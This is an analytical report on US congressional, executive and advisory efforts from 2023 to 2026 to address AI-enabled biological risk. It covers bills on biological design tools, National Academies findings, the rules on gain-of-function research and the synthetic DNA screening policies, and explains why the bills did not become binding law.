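Shortly after the report came out, Young introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025, S. 1387, with a House companion, H.R. 2756. The bill would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, which was the commission's first recommendation. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as a way to promote biotechnology and coordinate federal work on it. BioCentury wrote that it was unclear how a new office would fit with the Trump administration's efforts to shrink the government.

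The commission's recommendations on data led to bills in 2026. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, S. 4069 and H.R. 7907, corresponds to recommendation 4.1b, under which NIST would define what makes biological data ready for use in AI models. The commission wanted to require researchers who produce large datasets with federal money to meet the resulting standards, with some exemptions. This is the closest it came to proposing a duty connected with training biological models, and the aim was to make data more useful rather than to make models safer. According to an NSCEB press release, a bipartisan group from both chambers introduced the Web of Biological Data Act, S. 4770 and H.R. 9307, on 11 June 2026 to carry out recommendation 4.1a.

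The biosecurity recommendation took longer to reach Congress than the one for a coordination office. Axios (2025) reported in August that a bipartisan bill on safe and responsible biotechnology was coming. In January 2026, Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the synthesis screening bill. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) describes the bill as partly inspired by the commission's call for reform.

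The commission says 40 of its recommendations had seen "bipartisan legislative action" by 1 August 2026 (NSCEB (2026)), up from 35 two months earlier. That is a much looser standard than enactment, but the annual defence law that President Trump signed in December 2025 did contain biotechnology provisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026).

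## What did other congressional panels and outside commissions recommend?

Some of Congress's other advisers went further than the NSCEB and recommended oversight of biological AI models themselves. Pannu, a physician and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, made the most specific request, asking a House subcommittee in December 2025 to let a federal center decide which biological models were dangerous. The National Academies studied design tools in the most depth. They wanted the government to monitor the tools but proposed no duties for developers. Two panels of members of Congress dealt with biology only briefly.

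### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

Party leaders set up both panels without a statute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran the Senate's AI working group with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who also chaired the NSCEB. In May 2024 they published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which covers biology mainly in its list of work to fund. The senators wanted the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments to assess biological and other threats that AI might make worse. They also supported using AI in chemical and biological synthesis, along with safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. Helping with synthesis is much of what design tools do, but the senators proposed no rules for the tools' developers. They also did not take up the licensing plan that Romney's group had sent them a month earlier.

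Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House's bipartisan AI task force in February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led it. The most important conclusion for design tools in its December 2024 report concerned open models, which anyone can download. The members saw limited evidence for restricting these models and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. Many design tools are open, so Congress would not have restricted most of them if it had followed this advice.

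But three months later, the National Academies noted that most risk assessments in this area had tested general chatbots, and that there was a distinct lack of data on the risks of biological design tools.

### What the National Academies found

President Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity, and a National Academies committee wrote the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Congress did not request the study, though it chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* excludes general chatbots and examines how much tools trained on biological data add to what a person could already do, considering three tasks of increasing difficulty.

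The easiest task was redesigning a toxin, which existing tools could do. The redesigned toxin might get past synthesis screening, but the committee expected any harm to be local because toxins do not spread from person to person.

Making an existing pathogen more harmful was more difficult. The committee thought that AI tools might predict some specific features related to virulence, but that there was too little data to predict much more. For example, a public database held over 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured how well the virus evades antibodies for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences without those measurements can learn which variants exist without learning which are more harmful. Harmful traits also tend to depend on several parts of a virus and on its host. Many viruses already mutate about as much as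 they can tolerate, so most further changes are likely to affect how well they survive and reproduce.

The hardest task was designing a new virus from scratch, which no tool could then do. The committee compared it with work on adeno-associated viruses, which cannot replicate on their own and which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers have unusually good data on which cells these viruses infect, but they still cannot reliably redirect one to a different cell type in a single attempt. They use AI to generate many variants, then narrow these down over several rounds of laboratory testing.

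This comparison is good evidence that the tools can't replace experiments. It is weaker evidence about a government weapons program, which could run many rounds of testing. Since the study came out, researchers have made viable bacteriophages from AI-generated genomes. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) cites recent work showing that AI can be used to produce novel viruses.

### Watching for dangerous data

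The committee's main recommendation on risk was that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) develop an "if-then" strategy. Officials would decide in advance which new datasets and capabilities to look for and how to respond to each. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence.

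Monitoring datasets suits biology better than a compute threshold does. The committee reasoned that a dangerous model would first need a large, high-quality dataset, as AlphaFold did. Officials who monitored such datasets would have some warning, even if the eventual model was small and took little compute to train.

Judging when a condition has been met is harder. One of the committee's examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", which would lead officials to assess the risk of bioweapon development. Bacteriophages are viruses and can replicate, so the recent results arguably meet the condition, although people could disagree about "predictably". The committee wanted the thresholds to lead to "risk assessment and mitigation", but it did not specify what officials could do if an assessment found a serious risk, or propose any power over developers.

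Its other recommendations would make design tools more capable. Federal agencies would fund AI-ready biological datasets, make them public, and train advanced models on them. They would also fund the use of design tools to develop drugs and vaccines, and set up an industry partnership that could start work quickly in an emergency, as Operation Warp Speed did with COVID-19 vaccines. The aims are reasonable, but these measures, like the NSCEB's data proposals, could also help an attacker. The committee addressed this risk only by suggesting that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful" for research that could help both defenders and attackers.

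The committee also called for more research on synthesis screening, including the use of biological AI tools to recognize dangerous orders. The synthesis bill that Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in 2026 would assign some of this work to NIST.

### Private groups

In June 2025 two non-profits, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, held a private roundtable in Washington for more than 50 experts. Staff from the offices of Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan attended, as did NSCEB officials. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants distinguished the risks of chatbots from those of design tools, much as Sandbrink had. They suggested that chatbots should refuse dangerous requests more firmly and that riskier design tools should have more rigorous oversight.

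Participants also gave reasons to doubt that rules for individual models would be enough. People increasingly link several models and laboratory systems together, so testing one model may reveal little about the whole system. Tests also become outdated quickly. One participant noted that research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. The federation's policy options included a federal team to evaluate models quickly and access controls based on a model's risk. It offered these options for discussion and did not claim that the participants endorsed them.

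Former officials and other experts, not Congress, founded the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2014. It is now based at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Its 2024 *National Blueprint for Biodefense* was a broad plan for organizing the country's defences against biological threats. The commission also keeps a list of technologies it wants the government to invest in, called the Apollo Program for Biodefense. It added AI as the sixteenth priority in July 2026, after a public meeting on the subject in June.

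The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes two kinds of model separately. According to the commission, large language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance" on engineering pathogens, while biological design tools can design new proteins and predict the effects of genetic changes. Its recommendations are not divided by model type. They call for investment in disease surveillance, drugs and vaccines, methods for tracing an attack to its source, the evaluation of AI models, and synthesis screening that adapts to new threats. The added work would fall mostly to government agencies and their contractors.

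*Deterrence by Resilience*, from a Harvard group (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), also makes separate recommendations on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and synthesis screening.

### What Pannu asked the House to do

The Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and biology on 17 December 2025. The House version of the AI risk assessment bill had stalled in the full committee two years earlier.

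Of Pannu's five requests, the one most specific to design tools was that Congress authorize CAISI to define the "narrow subset" of biological models that could cause large-scale harm. CAISI would list dangerous capabilities, review the list at least every six months, and develop tests to be used before developers build a model and again before they release it. If anyone built a model that could design working viruses of many kinds, the developer might have to keep its code and weights private.

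CAISI was already testing chatbots with the leading AI companies, but Pannu said biological models had "not received the same treatment". For chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots, the request was therefore limited to enough money for CAISI to track their benefits and risks closely.

Under this plan, Congress would not have to write a lasting definition of a dangerous biological model. An express grant of authority would also probably hold up better in court than an agency's reading of a vague statute, especially since *Loper Bright*. But CAISI is part of NIST, which does not regulate industry. Congress would have to give CAISI or another agency enforcement powers before anyone could make a university laboratory keep its model private.

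Pannu also wanted the White House science office to write a framework for controlling access to a small amount of especially sensitive data, such as comprehensive records of how a pandemic pathogen's genes affect its behaviour. Pannu's team had proposed five levels of control, with approved researchers using the most sensitive data in secure computing environments. The National Academies' committee had worried about the same kind of data but proposed testing models once the data became available. Pannu's controls would apply earlier, before anyone could download the data. Vaccine researchers also need such data, and they would have to apply for access.

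Pannu also asked Congress to have the National Institutes of Health, which was then revising its biosafety rules, specify when a human expert must review designs from generative models. The existing rules are based on the assumption that researchers choose each genetic change and can therefore judge how dangerous the result might be. A generative model may draw on anything in its training data, so a researcher may not know what a new design will do. The rules apply to federally funded research, so they could reach many of the university laboratories that build and use design tools. However, they would cover experiments with a design, not the release of the model that produced it.

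The remaining request was for a law on synthesis screening that puts one agency in charge. Cotton and Klobuchar introduced such a bill six weeks later. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology took up biosecurity again on 16 September 2026, in a hearing titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*. Franz was one of three witnesses.

### Did the hearing keep chatbots and design tools apart?

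In written testimony, Pannu described the risks of biological models as relatively neglected and also acknowledged that AI agents were making these models easier for non-experts to use.

The members mostly spoke about AI in general. Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, referred in a prepared statement to "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence". Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, spoke about AI helping "bad actors" develop bioweapons. Both spent most of their time on the Trump administration's public health policies, which they said had left the country less prepared for any pandemic. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, John Joyce, mentioned protein modelling as one of AI's benefits for medicine, then asked whether safeguards were keeping up with AI technology as a whole.

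The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* excerpts only exchanges with Republican members. Dan Crenshaw, who had introduced the House risk assessment bill with Eshoo, asked how AI could help identify biological threats. Matthew McKnight, whom the Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists as general manager of Ginkgo Biosecurity, replied that "biodesign tools" could be used in reverse to work out what an unfamiliar sequence does. Diana Harshbarger asked about early warning signs of misuse, and McKnight described software that estimates whether someone has engineered an organism. His company works on such technology, so it had an interest in the answer.

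Russ Fulcher asked which parts of President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research could stop these threats, and what else Congress should do. Pannu pointed to the order's call for a law making synthesis screening mandatory nationwide.

Members could discuss screening or detection without distinguishing between kinds of AI model, but they would need to make that distinction to discuss Pannu's request about CAISI. A member who thinks of AI as one technology could reasonably conclude that CAISI's tests of chatbots already cover the problem.

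## What did the White House require while Congress had passed no law?

While the bills stalled, two presidents acted on AI and biology, mostly by attaching conditions to federal research money. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required some developers of biological AI models to report to the government, but that requirement lasted less than 15 months. The two policies the Trump administration issued in 2026 cover laboratory experiments and DNA purchases by people who take federal funds, and require very little of the developers of design tools.

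### Reporting by developers, 2023 to 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), required the Commerce Department to make companies developing powerful models report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order based this rule on the Defense Production Act, an older law that gives the president some powers over private industry. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences brought some of the largest design tools under the rule.

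The order's testing provisions suited chatbots better than biological design tools. Until NIST wrote its own guidance, companies had to report any tests of whether their models lowered the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". Sandbrink had worried that design tools might make such weapons more appealing to governments, and a company could have complied without considering that risk. The order also required the Energy Department to develop tests for whether AI could generate outputs that represent biological threats, which would cover DNA sequences as well as written advice.

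The reporting section set no penalty of its own. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and no later executive measure restored the reporting duty for developers of biological models.

### Screening as a condition of funding

Executive Order 14110 also made screening of synthetic DNA a condition of federal research funding, though *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's CSET, described this as a new "regulation" for federally funded research. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released a screening framework on 29 April 2024. Suppliers did not have to follow it, but recipients of federal life-science funding had to buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that did, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

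The White House's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented screening as a way to limit the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". Funding agencies then had to add the screening condition to their own agreements. The Department of Energy's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Framework* (2024), for example, applied it to all the department's funding announcements and the resulting agreements.

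Suppliers had a lot of discretion under the framework. They were to check each 200-letter stretch of an order for sequences of concern, a rule due to change in October 2026, but they could use any software they liked (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). They also vouched for their own compliance. A supplier could therefore follow the framework honestly and still ship a dangerous AI-designed sequence that its software did not recognize.

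The framework outlasted the order that had called for it. Parts of it were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

### The May 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), is mainly about "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread and could have serious consequences for society. It does not mention AI. It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the screening framework, and 120 days to do the same with the government's policy on risky pathogen research.

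The order made the penalties for grant recipients much heavier. Agencies had to state in every life-science grant and contract that a violation could end the recipient's funding immediately and bar it from new funding for up to five years. A researcher's violation could also count against the university. Recipients had to agree that compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This should make it easier for the government to sue under the False Claims Act, which applies to people who obtain federal money through false statements, but only when the statements were material.

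Officials had 180 days to write a strategy for privately funded work, including steps toward screening outside federally funded research. If the government lacked the legal authority to carry out the strategy, they had to send the President a proposal for legislation.

OSTP missed the August deadline by 15 months. As late as July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether anyone had replaced either policy. The order told agencies to make sure researchers used suppliers that followed the "updated Framework", which did not yet exist. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues wrote that the order had cancelled the earlier funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain.

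The administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during this gap. The plan warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It again proposed screening as the remedy. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan called for every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and for a way to enforce this.

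The plan's term, "scientific research", is broader than "life sciences", the term used in the order and in the policy that followed. A company with a federal physics grant and a privately funded biology laboratory would have fallen under the plan's description, but the later policy might not cover it. The plan itself did not bind any buyer or supplier. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

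### Experiments are covered, but software mostly isn't

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might turn into such research, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

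The policy replaces the government's earlier lists with seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or making a vaccine less effective against it. The definition of a biological agent includes "bioengineered, or synthesized" components of microorganisms. An AI-designed virus could therefore count even if officials did not know of it. The NSCEB thought lists worked badly for such cases.

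But the rules apply to the experiment and generally not to the computer work that precedes it. Suppose a federally funded university team trains a model to predict which changes to a viral protein would let the virus escape a vaccine. The policy does not prohibit training the model or using it to design variants, because this is "purely computational" research. The policy would apply if the team then sought money to make one of those viruses. An agency could not fund the work if it had a substantial risk of producing a virus that escapes the vaccine and could seriously harm society. If that outcome were only possible, the panel would have to review the project first.

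There is one exception for computational work. The policy prohibits federal funding for research in a "country of concern", and for research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals on a government list, even if the research involves only software. The May 2025 order gave China as an example of such a country. An American university could not use a federal grant for a protein model that a partner laboratory trains in China, however harmless the model.

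The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and applicants for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether their project meets the definition of dangerous research. So a university group seeking a grant to build a protein model would probably have to sign such a statement. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Officials could perhaps apply this rule to a dangerous model, although that part of the policy does not mention models.

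There are good reasons to exempt software, since many designs fail in the laboratory and vaccine developers need to predict which variants might escape their vaccines. The exemption is harder to defend when a model is open-source, because people with no federal funding can download it and do the laboratory work themselves. The serious harms the policy is meant to prevent can include an "information hazard", or knowledge that people could use to cause harm, but the policy does not explain why a model that provides such knowledge should be exempt.

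OSTP will also convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy gives this group no power to approve, test or stop anything, although Nextgov described it as a new oversight body.

Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The penalties are those in the May 2025 order. Institutions with federal life-science funding must also look for dangerous research they fund with other money and report it every year. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so could affect their chances of getting federal money later. In a footnote to the policy, the U.S. government acknowledged that stopping all such research would take a new statute, and it left the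 options for privately funded work to an interagency group. The 180-day deadline for a strategy on that work had passed almost nine months earlier.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The May 2025 order suspended potentially dangerous federally funded research, and that suspension continues until the new system is ready.

### Certified suppliers and a 50-letter minimum

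The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaced the 2024 framework, appeared on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage by *Science*, reported that the policy's requirements phase in over 340 days. They take full force in October 2027.

Recipients of federal life-science funding, and anyone they pass that funding to, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. NTI explains that to qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) with a system that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report any concerns it can't resolve, and keep its records for at least eight years. The screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A supplier's own word will no longer be enough, because NIST will test suppliers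 and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

A case from 2006 shows why the minimum length matters. Epstein and colleagues recount that a reporter for the *Guardian* invented a company and ordered 78 letters of the smallpox genome to a house in London. That fragment is shorter than the 200-letter stretches in the 2024 framework, but it meets the new policy's minimum. But shorter sequences are more likely to match something dangerous by chance, so suppliers may have more false alarms to investigate.

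王 reported that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought that 50 letters still left a gap, because someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together. That takes skill, and Epstein and colleagues note that some biosecurity specialists consider ordering short pieces only the first step in a complicated process.

Benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones. Gronvall also worried that the policy does not address ways of altering DNA without making it from scratch.

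The policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers but "not necessarily" on developers of biological design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its protection against AI-designed sequences will depend on NIST, which has warned that current screening tools might not detect them. NIST will maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them. A good algorithm could flag an unlisted sequence, but one that only looks for close matches would still miss many AI-designed sequences.

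### The same order from two buyers

Suppose that in November 2027 a federally funded university laboratory and a privately funded company use the same open-source design tool and generate the same 900-letter DNA sequence. It encodes a protein of about 300 amino acids that works like a known toxin but doesn't closely resemble one.

The laboratory has to use a certified supplier, which screens the sequence and checks that the laboratory is legitimate. The authorities are notified if the system flags the order. The supplier also keeps a record, which investigators could consult until at least November 2035 if the system missed the order. A laboratory that bought from an uncertified supplier could lose its grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government could also hold the university responsible.

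The company can buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells only to private customers does not have to screen the sequence, ask who the company is or keep a record. The company might choose a certified supplier that screens all orders, but NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to screen private customers' orders. The tool's developer has no duty under the policy in either case.

However, if the DNA encoded a working version of a toxin on the government's select agent list, both buyers would have to follow the rules for that toxin, regardless of funding. Their obligations differ most for a new protein that is not on the list, which is where design tools add most to the danger.

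The company's position would change if it accepted even a small federal life-science grant. The 2024 framework applied to purchases made with federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new policy requires recipients to buy "exclusively" from certified suppliers, which suggests that it also covers purchases made with their own money.

### Can the policy reach private buyers, and will it last?

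Officials hope that suppliers will extend screening to all their customers. The policy encourages this, as NTI notes, but provides no way to enforce it. Large suppliers may do it anyway, since many of their customers have federal grants and a single procedure is simpler to run. A supplier with no federally funded customers does not have this reason to screen. S. 3741 would close this gap by binding suppliers directly.

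A later administration could also revise or withdraw the policy without Congress's approval, as President Trump did when he rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. The policy calls for a review at least every four years. This uncertainty may discourage suppliers from spending much on certification, especially if few of their customers have federal grants.

The most immediate problem is money for NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the funds, according to 王. Suppliers need a verified screening system to qualify. If NIST has verified none by October 2027, federally funded laboratories will have no certified supplier unless the government delays the requirement.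 The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would authorize some money for related work at NIST, but has not become law.

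## Why did none of these bills become binding law?

Most of the bills stopped in committee, as most bills do, and several would have bound nobody outside government even if enacted. These facts may be connected, because the proposals that won votes were mainly for studies, guidance or voluntary standards. None of the bills that would have required DNA screening or AI model testing appears to have had a committee vote by December 2026.

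The best-documented failure involves two proposals from July 2023. Versions of both were added to a large pandemic preparedness bill, but they had been dropped by December 2024, days before the larger bill failed. Most other explanations are inferences, because members of Congress rarely say why they let a bill lapse.

### Whom would the bills have bound?

Health officials would have produced a risk assessment under S. 2399 and a strategy under S. 2346. S. 2356 would have led to voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers. None of the three bills would have changed the legal duties of AI developers or DNA companies.

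S. 2400 would have led to screening rules for suppliers and equipment makers, and to limits on where recipients of federal funds could buy. But the health department would first have had to write those rules, and the bill set no deadline for doing so, so it might have been law for years before any supplier had to screen an order.

The table gives the furthest step that each proposal had reached by December 2026.

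| Proposal | Furthest step | Who would have had new duties outside government |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2399 and H.R. 4704 (2023), AI risk assessment | Committee referral | Nobody |
| S. 2346 (2023) and S. 501 (2025), AI threat strategy | Committee referral | Nobody |
| S. 2356 (2023), screening guidance | Committee approval, as part of S. 2333 | Nobody |
| S. 2400 and H.R. 4702 (2023), compulsory screening | Committee referral | DNA suppliers, equipment makers, federally funded buyers |
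| S. 4178 (2024) and S. 3952 (2026), AI testbeds | Committee approval in 2024 | Nobody |
| H.R. 9194 (2024) and H.R. 3029 (2025), screening standards | House passage in July 2026 | Nobody |
| S. 5616 (2024), review of powerful AI models | Introduction, two weeks before the Congress ended | Developers of the largest models, large data centers |
| S. 2938 (2025), AI testing program | Committee referral | Developers of the largest models |
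| S. 3741 (2026), compulsory screening | Committee referral | DNA suppliers, equipment makers, federally funded buyers |

H.R. 3029, the only bill in the table to have passed a chamber, contains no mandates. But avoiding mandates was not enough to advance S. 2399 or S. 2346, which would have required nothing of anyone outside government. The U.S. Senate took no separate action on either bill after referring them to its health committee.

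### How rare is enactment?

Each chamber numbers its bills in order. By the last weeks of the 118th Congress, the Senate had reached S. 5616 and the House H.R. 10545, for a total of more than 16,000 bills. Congress enacted 274 laws in those two years, or about 1.7% of that total. If each of the table's seven proposals from the 118th Congress had a 1.7% chance of becoming law, there was about an 89% chance that all seven would fail.

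This calculation is rough because it treats the seven proposals as independent, and the total includes many bills that their sponsors never expected to pass. It also leaves out proposals that lapse as separate bills but become law as part of a larger act, so the larger bills are better evidence of what Congress was willing to enact.

### What the pandemic preparedness bill contained

The most promising larger bill was the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), S. 2333, which would have renewed the main law on public health emergencies through 2028. Bob Casey (D-PA), Mitt Romney, Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Bill Cassidy (R-LA) introduced it on 18 July 2023. The health committee approved it two days later, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Markey, Budd and Hickenlooper introduced their own bills on 18 and 19 July, which suggests they wanted those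 bills included in this one.

They partly succeeded. Section 405 of the committee's version would have required the health department to update its synthesis screening guidance within a year. It used the same description of dangerous sequences as S. 2356, but the guidance would still have been voluntary.

Section 407 would have required the health department to seek a contract with the National Academies, within 45 days of enactment, for a study of how AI might threaten "health security". The Academies would have had two years to report, and the department a year after that to tell Congress what it had done about the risks.

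The committee probably drew on S. 2399 for section 407. Both texts referred to "technical advancements in artificial intelligence" and gave open-source models and large language models as examples. S. 2399 listed the two side by side, while section 407 covered "open-source artificial intelligence models, such as large language models". That wording included large language models only as an example of open-source models, and it did not mention biological design tools. However, section 407 required more of officials than S. 2399 in some ways. It set deadlines, required reports to Congress, and called for the Academies to identify gaps in the government's powers and recommend improvements.

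Neither section would have bound a company, but section 401 of the same bill might have. It would have expanded the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service describes that program as the only part of federal biosafety and biosecurity oversight with enforceable legal penalties under an overarching law. Section 401 would have treated an agent or toxin as listed if it was "synthetically derived with virulence or toxicity characteristics of a listed agent or toxin".

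That definition depends on what a molecule does, not on its sequence. If a design tool generated a protein that works like a regulated toxin, the definition would have covered it, even if no screening software detected the resemblance. A laboratory that made the protein would have needed the same authorization as one that handled the natural toxin. But the design tool's developer would have had no duty to test the tool or restrict access to it.

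The Senate HELP Committee's summary, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, described section 401 as clarifying that the program covers "functionally equivalent variants or synthetic products". The bill's text went further, also covering any DNA or RNA that encodes "components contributing to" a listed agent's ability to cause disease or spread. Many laboratories hold such fragments for harmless purposes and would have depended on the health secretary for exemptions.

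Some biosecurity advocates thought the synthesis section was worse than having no section. In *Using PAHPA to Address Biosecurity Threats*, D'Souza (2023) wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House committees that the section would create a database of harmful sequences without stopping companies from making and shipping them. The database might help an attacker choose a sequence. D'Souza, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, asked Congress to put the screening requirements of President Biden's new executive order into law and apply them to private companies as well.

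### How the AI and synthesis clauses disappeared

S. 2333 was placed on the Senate's calendar of bills awaiting floor action on 6 September 2023, and LegiScan lists no later action. The bill also contained measures on COVID-19 vaccine injuries, drug shortages and a study of replacing drug patents with prizes. Any of these could have lost it votes, so its failure to reach the floor is weak evidence of members' views on AI or synthetic DNA.

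The pandemic law had another chance in December 2024, when congressional leaders negotiated a large package to keep the government funded. A draft of the package's health provisions, dated 16 December, included a title on pandemic preparedness, but no section heading in that title mentions AI, gene synthesis or synthetic versions of listed agents. Judging by the headings, only two of the seven biosecurity sections in S. 2333 remained, one on high-containment laboratories and the other on research in countries of concern. A brief reference to AI could have remained under another heading, but a study or a guidance requirement would normally have had its own heading.

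The clauses therefore seem to have disappeared before the public fight over the package began. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, says that congressional leaders reached a bipartisan agreement on 17 December and that President-elect Trump and his adviser Elon Musk opposed it. *Congress Fails to Advance Year-End Packages With Health Extenders*, by Hunt and Herrin, reports that the House failed to advance that package and then, on 19 December, a smaller one, H.R. 10515.

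The next day both chambers approved a third version, H.R. 10545, whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *American Relief Act, 2025* (2024). The bill extended only some of the pandemic law's authorities, and only until 31 March 2025, according to *December* (2024), an update from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO). Trump and Musk's opposition explains why Congress did not renew the whole pandemic law that month, but not the loss of the AI and synthesis clauses, since the agreement they opposed apparently contained neither.

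Ron Wyden (D-OR) and Sanders tried again on 6 March 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025), S. 891. Like the December package, it began with Medicaid and included a Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act. If Wyden and Sanders copied the December text, their bill also had no separate AI or synthesis sections. LegiScan labels the bill bipartisan, but only because Sanders is formally an independent. Both sponsors sit with the Democrats, who were in the minority by then. The Senate referred S. 891 to the Finance Committee, and LegiScan lists no later action.

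### What the defence law included

The annual defence authorization was a more reliable route because Congress passed one in each of these years, but none of these acts required DNA screening or the testing of biological models. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had still not enacted a law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, including its use in the biological sciences.

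Congress did enact another proposal that the NSCEB supported, which supporters had first proposed as a separate bill, the BIOSECURE Act. It became part of the defence law for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The law restricts federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment and services from certain companies with ties to foreign adversaries, chiefly China. It also restricts contracts with businesses that use those suppliers in their government work.

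The BIOSECURE Act had several advantages over the bills on AI and DNA screening. Members could present it as a defence against China, which made it easy to include in a defence bill. It worked mainly through federal purchasing, so Congress did not have to create a regulator for the whole market. It also avoided the difficult question of which sequences or AI models are dangerous, because it identified suppliers by their ownership and foreign connections. S. 2399, S. 2346 and S. 2400 amended public health law or assigned tasks to health officials, so they fit best in the pandemic bill, which stalled.

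Even with these advantages, the BIOSECURE Act needed more than one attempt. The House passed it by 306 votes to 81 in September 2024, but Congress left it out of that year's defence law. H.R. 3029, the bill on screening standards, reached a similar stage when the House passed it in July 2026. A proposal's failure to get into one must-pass bill is therefore weak evidence that Congress has rejected it.

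The purchasing limits place enforceable restrictions on some buyers and contractors, but they do not require anyone to screen an order or test a model. They are therefore consistent with the finding that none of the AI and screening bills became binding law. The limits could also exclude a supplier that screens. Mehta and Hopkins note that the 2024 version of the BIOSECURE Act named the Chinese company BGI, which belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and says it follows the consortium's screening rules.

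### Did committee boundaries or gridlock stop the bills?

No single committee handles biosecurity. The Senate sent Markey and Budd's AI bills to its health committee, but Hawley and Blumenthal's AI testing bill and the 2026 screening bill to the Commerce Committee. In the House, the Science Committee handled the bill on screening standards, while H.R. 10197, the screening bill of August 2026, went to Energy and Commerce. Responsibility in the executive branch is similarly divided, and NTI argues that this creates gaps in oversight. Mehta and Hopkins say that conflicts over jurisdiction, among other things, endanger even bipartisan bills.

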